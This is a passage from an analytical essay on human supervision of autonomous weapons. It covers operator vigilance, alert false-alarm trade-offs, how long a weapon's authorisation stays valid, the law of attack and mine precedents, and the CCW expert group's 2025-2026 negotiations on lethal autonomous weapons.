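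His method worked because he checked about every minute and a half and nothing in the simulation became unmanageable between checks. An operator supervising a slow surveillance vessel could probably do the same, but the officer ashore can check only once a week.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues then tried to teach his habit with a chime. Nine MIT students each did two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that prompted them to look at the screen and one without. The chimes had no overall benefit, and some people found them confusing because they were already paying attention. The most distracted participant seemed to follow the chimes and scored above the group average with them, but one person is weak evidence. The students ignored the task only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in Hart's experiment, which used a similar task, so choosing the right people may matter more than reminding them.

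### What happens when the target is rare

People miss rare things even when they aren't tired. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up faster on pictures without one, as if they had learned that looking longer wasn't worth it.

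Rushing explains some of this. In another laboratory, people who could take back their last answer often caught their own mistakes. This is encouraging for slow operations, where there is usually time to check an answer again.

Some targets are far rarer than one in a hundred. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from a phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items, and found that players were very bad at spotting the rarest ones. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players seemed to sense how often each item appeared and gave low priority to those that almost never did. The size of the effect may not carry over to a navy, because players risk nothing by missing an item, but the mechanism plausibly does, because officers also learn what usually turns up.

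Changing the question people must answer may help. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments in which people had to pick out whichever item looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect without any training. By analogy, the officer ashore could be required to name the strangest detail in each weekly message instead of confirming that all is well. That still would not have revealed the sale of the two submarines, because the messages never mentioned it. She would have had to hear of it elsewhere and connect it with a vehicle she thought about once a week.

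### Ninety days with three events

Suppose an armed surface vessel patrols for 90 days with a constant link to shore, and officers watch it in eight-hour shifts, 270 in all. Three times during the patrol, something happens that needs a human decision, and the officer on duty has 20 minutes to make it. That is one event per 90 shifts, and the time allowed for all three decisions totals one hour out of 2,160. Mackworth's observers had a signal 36 times an hour, about 26,000 times as often.

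If three officers share the work equally, each will see an average of one event, but any given officer has about a 30% chance of seeing none in the three months. An officer who sees none would finish the patrol with no evidence that the watch had any purpose.

A system that alerts the officers to anything unusual might catch all three events but also give one false alarm a day. By the end of the patrol, it would have produced 93 alerts, of which only 3 were real, an average of 30 false alarms for each real one.

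This is still a large improvement if officers check every alert. At ten minutes each, 93 alerts take 15.5 hours, less than 1% of the time needed to watch continuously. But an officer who dismisses every alert without looking will be right 97% of the time. If officers wrongly dismissed 30% of the real alerts, the miss rate that Wolfe and colleagues found for their rarest targets, they would have about a one-in-three chance of handling all three correctly.

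Engineers could make the system less sensitive, so that it gives, say, one false alarm a week but misses one of the three events. About 13% of alerts would then be real, and officers might take all of them seriously and catch two events. If they dismissed 30% of the real alerts from the more sensitive system, they would catch 2.1 on average. Whether fewer false alarms are better therefore depends on how quickly officers stop believing the alerts, which a navy could measure in exercises.

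All of this assumes that the system can recognise an event. The undersea vehicle gave its match a confidence of 99%, so an alert for doubtful contacts would not have gone off.

### Catching up after a lapse

An officer who responds to a real alert then has to work out what is happening. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes how drivers who monitor an automated car tend to drift into other activities. The driving studies behind the five-second proposal measured recovery in seconds, but a driver who looks up can see the road, while an officer may need to reconstruct weeks of history.

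On the surface vessel's patrol, she might need five minutes to read the recent log, five to find the order that applies and ten to ask the intelligence staff who owns the ship on her screen, which would use up her 20 minutes. A summary of current orders and assumptions beside the alert could save much of that time if somebody kept it up to date.

An operator who is active during the watch may still be poorly informed. Hart's operators also had to answer questions from a simulated command centre about what was happening in their mission. Those who did the most with the system gave the least accurate answers. The correlation doesn't show that activity caused the errors, but it is a reason not to assume that a busy operator knows what is happening.

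### Remedies on shore

Rotating people restores attention, but if Mackworth's results apply, eight-hour shifts are much too long. Changing the watch every half hour would produce 48 handovers a day, and at each one the incoming officer may fail to learn something, as happened to the fourth officer who read the undersea vehicle's messages. It would be better for two officers to stay together for the whole shift and take turns at the screen, so that the one resting still knows what has happened.

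Condensed logs, which leave out uneventful periods, make better use of the time people spend monitoring. Devitt, using the Bluebottle as an example, proposes a log that records internal events, such as self-repair, failed sensors and lost communications, and external events, such as contact with other objects and any use of force. A much higher proportion of the entries would matter, so an officer should be less likely to skim them.

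Someone has to decide in advance what is too dull to log. If a fishing fleet moves a little closer to the patrol area each day, no single day's change may be large enough to appear in the log, and the officer would miss the trend. The vessel should therefore keep the full record, and officers should sometimes read a randomly chosen stretch of it.

The Bluebottle's other safeguard, handover to a remote operator, suits a slow vessel that can wait or change course while the operator catches up. It suits a weapon only if the weapon holds fire during the handover. Otherwise the operator takes charge of an attack already under way and is in the same position as the frigate officer.

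Scheduled reauthorisation, such as a weekly renewal of the torpedoes' permission, does not depend on anyone noticing anything. To keep the renewal from becoming a formality, the form could require the officer to enter which navies now operate the target class and the name of the intelligence officer who confirmed it that day. The navy could also occasionally test the officer, for example with a false report that an ally has bought the same submarine, to see whether she withholds permission. In laboratory searches, planting targets and giving feedback on them reduces misses, but mostly for the kinds of target that were planted.

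### When the link fails

Most of these remedies assume that people on shore can hear from the vehicle and answer it.

| Remedy | What happens without a link |
|---|---|
| Shift rotation | A rested officer has nothing to watch |
| Alerts | The alert waits on board until the next contact |
| Condensed log | The vehicle keeps writing it, but people read it after the event |
| Remote control | Nobody can take over |
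| Reauthorisation | The weapon locks or carries on, depending on what the navy chose beforehand |

Weekly contact is only slightly better than none. If the undersea vehicle raises an alert at a random moment, the alert waits an average of three and a half days for the next contact. If an encounter with a submarine lasts 20 minutes, there is about a 0.2% chance that the weekly contact happens during it. Operators ashore who pay better attention can therefore improve the next week's orders, but they can almost never influence the attack itself.

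Reauthorisation still works when the communications link is down, because the vehicle's torpedoes lock if no renewal arrives. If the vehicle instead carries on until someone recalls it, an outdated permission stays in force for as long as the link is down.

Because the lock depends on weekly contact, an enemy who can jam that contact can disarm the vehicle without finding it. A broken antenna would also disarm it. A navy worried about this would be tempted to make each permission last longer, perhaps a month instead of a week, so that one missed contact doesn't end the patrol. The vehicle could then keep attacking for up to a month after the facts had changed.

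## How long a weapon may act on an earlier decision

If a navy extends the permission to use torpedoes from a week to a month, it relies on the facts behind that permission staying true for longer. The orders the undersea vehicle's commander signed in March are justified only while those facts hold, but nothing in the orders indicates when one of them has changed.

Devitt's earlier chapter, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), proposes a Bayesian approach to justifying what such weapons do, in which beliefs come in degrees and should change as evidence arrives. Between the commander's decision and its effect, evidence keeps reaching people ashore, but the vehicle keeps acting on what the commander believed in March. An advance control directive can record those beliefs but can't update them.

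### How fast an authorisation decays

Suppose there is a constant 1% chance each day of a change that would make the commander want to withdraw or rewrite the orders. The figure is invented. The probability that every assumption still holds after t days is then roughly

P(t) = e^(−0.01t)

This gives about 74% after 30 days and 17% after 180. In August, about 150 days after the vehicle left port, the figure is 22%. A navy that wants to keep the figure above 95% can let its orders stand for about five days.

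The table shows how long orders can stand at other rates of change and other levels of confidence.

| Daily chance of a relevant change | To stay above 99% | To stay above 95% | To stay above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 days | 51 days | 105 days |
| 1% | 1 day | 5 days | 10.5 days |
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 12 hours | 1 day |

Orders usually rest on many facts, and the rates at which those facts change add up, so a rate of 1% a day is plausible even though a single change, such as a navy buying submarines, is rare. An assumption with a 0.1% daily chance of failing lasts almost three years on average, but ten independent assumptions like that have a combined rate of about 1% a day.

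How fast circumstances change matters as much as how much time has passed, so an hour-old decision can be more out of date than a month-old one. The frigate captain's decision to switch to automatic was only an hour old, but it depended partly on which aircraft were nearby, and that can change within minutes. If the chance of a relevant change is 1% each minute, the chance that nothing relevant has changed falls to 55% after an hour.

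A navy could estimate its own rate from experience. If there had been 20 relevant changes in total during 20 past patrols of 100 days each, the best estimate would be 1% a day. With so few events, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%, so the five days might be as few as three or as many as eight. Peacetime patrols would also be a poor guide to the rate in wartime.

### What the model leaves out

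In practice, assumptions don't fail at a constant rate. Some expire on a known date, as the promise to keep friendly submarines away does in September. Others become doubtful all at once, for example when ceasefire talks begin. Orders that might be safe for a month in a stalemate could need daily renewal the week talks begin.

Outdated orders also do no harm until the vehicle meets something to attack. If it has one encounter at a random time during a 150-day patrol, there is about a 48% chance that at least one assumption has failed by then. Whether the attack is wrong depends on which assumption failed. An ally's decision to send ships through a far corner of the area would be a reason to rewrite the orders, but it might not affect whether the vehicle should attack the submarine in front of it.

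Onboard checks slow the decay. Suppose the vehicle's own sensors catch 80% of relevant changes and make it hold fire. The chance of an undetected change is then only 0.2% a day, so the orders can stand for about 26 days at the 95% level, and the probability in August is 74% instead of 22%. But sensors can't detect every kind of change. A sonar might detect a fishing fleet moving into the area, but it could not detect the sale of the two submarines, because the sale did not change how they sounded.

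Contact with shore raises the probability that the facts behind a decision still hold, but only if somebody rechecks them. If the check is perfect, the probability falls to 93% just before each weekly renewal, or to 74% just before each monthly one. If an officer renews the permission without checking, the probability keeps falling, although the record will make it look as if the facts were rechecked.

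The model also can't show whether 95% is the right standard, which depends on how much harm a wrong attack would do and what the navy would lose by holding fire.

### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty applies however recently the attack was authorised, and existing law sets no time limit after which a decision to attack expires.

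This works well when the person who learns something can reach the weapon. The officer ashore can hardly be legally at fault for failing to cancel the orders between weekly contacts. More can be required of the people who planned the patrol, because Article 57 also obliges them to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. A legal adviser could have asked in February why the navy was sending an armed vehicle that nobody could reach for most of the week.

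The navy might reply that frequent contact would give away the vehicle's position and that, as Wood points out, soldiers can't steer an artillery shell after firing it either. But a shell lands within a minute or two, and very little can change in that time, so it is a weaker precedent for weapons that stay out of contact longer.

Article 57's detailed duties mainly protect civilians on land. For operations at sea, it requires "all reasonable precautions". The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, contains a closer equivalent of the duty to cancel. Some important military powers, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, never joined the protocol. Many lawyers think the duty to cancel binds them anyway as customary law. But at UN talks in September 2026, Türkiye put on record that accepting a shared text did not mean accepting it as settled customary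 law, according to a United Nations transcript.

### One strike or a whole patrol

These duties apply to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Each torpedo launch could therefore be a separate attack. But when Britain and several other states ratified the protocol, they declared that they would assess military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its isolated parts. So an attack can include several strikes, though it isn't obvious that it can include five months of waiting.

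If the whole patrol is one attack, the March decision can cover it, but the attack then lasts until the vehicle returns, and so does the duty to suspend it. For most of each week, the navy has no way to suspend it.

If each launch is a separate attack, the navy avoids that difficulty but faces another, because in March the commander could not verify a target that the vehicle had not yet encountered.

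The broad reading therefore makes the duty to cancel harder to satisfy, and the narrow reading does the same for the duty to verify. Neither makes the patrol plainly unlawful, since the law requires only what is feasible. But a navy shouldn't be able to use the broad reading to justify the commander's early decision and then switch to the narrow one when somebody asks who could have stopped the attack.

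The Red Cross prefers the smaller unit, the single attack. Its delegate said in the September session that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

### Time limits that states have set for mines

States have limited how long a weapon may act on an earlier decision before. At the Hague in 1907, they agreed not to lay drifting contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. The hour starts only when control ends, so a mine can stay live while it is still being controlled.

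The same convention sets no fixed time limit for anchored mines. They must become harmless if they break loose, and states must do their utmost to make them harmless after a limited time. If a state stops watching its anchored mines, it must warn shipping about the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. It makes sense to treat drifting mines differently because ships can avoid a field of anchored mines once they know where it is, but they can't know where a drifting mine will be.

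The hypothetical undersea vehicle falls in between, because it moves but stays within a defined area. The navy could publish that area, but a secret patrol would then lose much of its value. The convention also requires torpedoes to become harmless after missing their target. This is the only 1907 rule that clearly applies to the vehicle, and it covers only the last few minutes of the patrol.

In 1996, states went further and set limits in days through Amended Protocol II, on land mines. The protocol is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons. When armies scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

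The protocol sets no such figures for anti-vehicle mines that an army scatters. These must, "to the extent feasible", stop working once they no longer serve the military purpose for which the army laid them. This rule is closer to what everyone wants, but a mine can't detect that a front line has moved. Somebody has to guess beforehand how long the purpose will last and set a timer, which is the commander's problem in March on a smaller scale.

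The protocol doesn't cover anti-ship mines at sea, so it would not bind the navy here. It is still a useful precedent, because states that already had the general principles of distinction and precautions found it worthwhile to add a numerical limit. But it was easier to choose 30 days for one type of mine than it would be to choose a single limit for all autonomous weapons, which include both a ship's missile defence and a vehicle that patrols for months.

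### The American time and area requirement

Directive 3000.09 doesn't set a maximum number of days either. The 2023 version requires testing to give the U.S. Department of Defense enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version of this clause had a time requirement but no area requirement.

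The requirement is that a weapon stay within the time limit its commander intended, but the commander chooses that limit. If she intended a six-month patrol, a launch in the fifth month meets the requirement. It therefore works better against weapons that keep operating after their orders expire than against commanders who set too long a limit.

The Pentagon may already be replacing the wording. The June memorandum's deadline for an update fell in early September, based on the signing date given in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reported that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September.

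### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its operators

A time limit is only one of the ways to keep an old decision from doing harm. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison and colleagues divide the possible controls into three groups:

- Controls on the weapon limit what it may attack, for how long and over what area. They include mechanisms that shut it down.
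- Controls on the environment make the place where it operates more predictable, for example by using barriers, warnings or exclusion zones to keep civilians out.
- Controls through human-machine interaction let people supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

In the decay model, limits on duration shorten the time a weapon acts on a decision, controls on the environment slow change, and contact with an informed person resets the elapsed time to zero. Strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. The frigate captain can do very little to intervene within three seconds, but she can set up a return corridor for aircraft. A surveillance vessel with a permanent link can stay at sea for a long time because officers can keep correcting its orders.

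The undersea vehicle has little contact with people, and the navy can't keep other submarines away from it in open ocean. The navy would therefore have to rely on very strict controls on the weapon itself, with a short permission and a narrow choice of targets. A six-month permission with a list of acoustic signatures is too long and too broad.

### The UN text of December 2025

Diplomats have tried to write controls like these into an international text. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from 2024 to 2026, repeatedly revised a draft called the rolling text. In its 2023 report, the group had already called on states to limit the targets, duration and scope of these weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

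The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combined a few prohibitions with a longer list of measures. States would have to refrain from using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances of use. They should also:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake on its own
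- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

All of this was provisional, because the delegates had agreed that nothing was final until everything was.

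The draft sets no maximum duration, so a navy could argue that six months counts as a limit. The deactivation clause also lets a state choose between timely human action and a mechanism on the weapon. That is sensible for a vehicle out of contact, and a weekly lock on its torpedoes would presumably satisfy the clause. But the draft does not define "timely". For a ship's defences it would have to mean within a few seconds, and the frigate officer's case shows that a button that works that fast may still be of little use.

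Limiting a weapon to one engagement before it needs new permission prevents a mistaken attack from turning into a series of them, which a time limit can't do. Such a limit would also make the argument about the meaning of "attack" much less important, because a mission with one engagement contains only one strike. The vehicle's two torpedoes already limit it to two launches, but a land vehicle carrying hundreds of rounds would have no such natural limit.

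The clause on mission parameters addresses a weapon that changes its own task. In the undersea case, circumstances changed while the task stayed the same, so the vehicle would comply with the clause even if it fired on a neutral submarine.

The prohibition on effects that people can't anticipate and limit is better suited to that case, although the result depends on which circumstances count. In March, the commander could reasonably expect any submarine with that signature to be hostile, but by August nobody who knew about the sale could. If the circumstances that count are those at the moment of attack, lawful use could become unlawful in July without anyone in the navy noticing.

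### What delegates cut in September 2026

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus. According to IANS, citing the Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave.

Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". Delegates removed references to ethical considerations and to the weapons' design and development. The group says the final version still contains a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement of human control and judgment, and restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law.

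*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the adopted report more closely with the rolling text of June 2026. The table combines the accounts.

| Safeguard in the earlier drafts | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Human judgment and control | Kept, reworded as "control and human judgment" |
| Ban on use if people can't anticipate and limit the effects | Cut |
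| Limit on the number of engagements | Cut |
| Human approval for substantial changes to targets or mission | Cut |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Cut |
| Limits on duration and area | No reported deletion |
| Timely deactivation | No reported deletion |

Hankyoreh 21's list of deletions doesn't include the clauses on duration, area or deactivation, so they may well have survived, but the published comparisons don't confirm this or give their final wording. Some of the clauses had already become weaker before the last day. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The Red Cross pointed out that the clauses with "can" required users only to be able to do certain things, not to do them. A navy could therefore comply by fitting a weapon with a timer, even if it never set the timer.

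The clause on mission parameters seems to have been deleted very late. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging delegates to retain it. Türkiye also referred to such a clause in a statement before the final evening session, saying that it did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised.

The requirement of predictability was missing from the December draft, and in January Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for it to be restored. It was back by June but was removed again in September. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for the systems to be predictable.

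For slow weapons, the biggest loss is probably the ban on use when people can't anticipate and limit the effects. The United States wanted to drop it because it duplicated another paragraph requiring any use to comply with international law. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". Its delegates said the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, but doesn't require users to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. Austria, quoted in Hankyoreh 21, was baffled by objections to a paragraph that nobody had questioned for years.

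The American and Israeli objections don't fit together well. If the paragraph only repeated existing law, then the law already requires people to anticipate a weapon's effects, and Israel denied that it does. This disagreement suggests the paragraph was worth keeping, because it would have settled a point states evidently disagree on.

### Whether control has to be constant

States disagreed over changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest continuing human control over a weapon while it operates. Its delegate said people might exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Portugal and Pakistan worried that once "human" no longer came before "control", states could read it to include control by a machine. Greece preferred the original but accepted the new wording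 because the accompanying text made clear that people exercise the control. Britain was more willing to separate the two ideas, and argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the broader set of controls that keep a weapon within the law.

Singapore objected to another proposal, which would require people to keep the ability to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Singapore described this difficulty accurately, and the frigate faces it too. But the difficulty comes from the speed of the engagement, so it doesn't justify giving up that ability over a weapon that patrols for months.

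Türkiye went furthest. In its final statement, it said it understood the text not to require "constant direct human control over the operation of a weapon system" at every phase. This is one country's reading and not part of the agreed report, but few delegations seem to disagree with the basic point. The Red Cross itself told the same meeting that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, as long as people control its effects.

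The main disagreement is about what must replace constant control. Türkiye and Israel hold that a person's earlier authorisation can replace much of it. The Red Cross also accepts earlier decisions, but only with firm limits on where, when and against what they apply. Bangladesh added that human judgment must remain meaningful in the circumstances where the weapon uses force, and should not become "merely remote or procedural".

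### The Red Cross's 2026 proposals

In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended two further rules for a binding treaty. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which are military however they are being used. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or current use. For example, an army might store ammunition in a school and move it out the next day.

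Restricting a weapon to targets that are military objects by nature in effect makes its authorisation go out of date more slowly. A tank will still be a military object next week, but a school that was a lawful target on Monday may have children in it by Wednesday. The Red Cross similarly argues that objects that are military by nature are much less likely to be protected by the time the weapon strikes.

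Neither rule would have protected the neutral submarine. The ban would presumably not apply, because the vehicle targets the vessel and not its crew. The other rule would not have helped either, because a submarine is military by nature, whoever owns it. The sale changed the submarine's legal status, but the vehicle could recognise only what kind of object it was.

At the meeting, the Red Cross also supported restoring the limit on the number of engagements. It argued that the measures were all necessary but that their details would vary from one weapon to another, and it did not propose a maximum number of days or square kilometres. This is reasonable, given how much rates of change differ. But without numbers, outsiders will find it hard to show that any particular duration is too long.

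### Whether existing law is enough

The United States objects to requiring "human control" partly because it believes existing humanitarian law contains no such requirement. American delegates also argue that fixed formulas could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities, and in March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

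Russia made a similar case a week after the group adopted its report. The Russian delegate told a preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that Russia saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called human control important but wanted to leave its form to each state. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does.

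The objection to fixed formulas has some merit. A treaty limit of 30 days would be far too long for a drone over a city and needlessly short for a vehicle that officers can contact every hour. And no written limit will help much if a commander wants to evade it.

But a duty of good faith doesn't specify how often a commander must recheck the facts. She could honestly believe in March that a five-month permission was reasonable, and so could everyone who reviewed it. The mine rules dealt with this sort of uncertainty by setting figures for particular weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, or it could require each state to set an expiry date and justify it. Neither approach would require anyone to watch the weapon constantly. Existing law also doesn't settle what "attack" means for weapons that wait for months.

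### Two more years of talks

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, most members supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing Swiss public broadcasting. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) says the outcome fell short of what the UN and humanitarian organisations had repeatedly asked for.

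Under the new mandate, a group of experts has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told Anews and other reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a recent UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

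The experts could restore the limit on engagements and the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate. Support for a treaty is wide and by September included 70 of the convention's own members, a majority. But decisions under the convention generally need consensus, so the states that removed these clauses in September can block them again.
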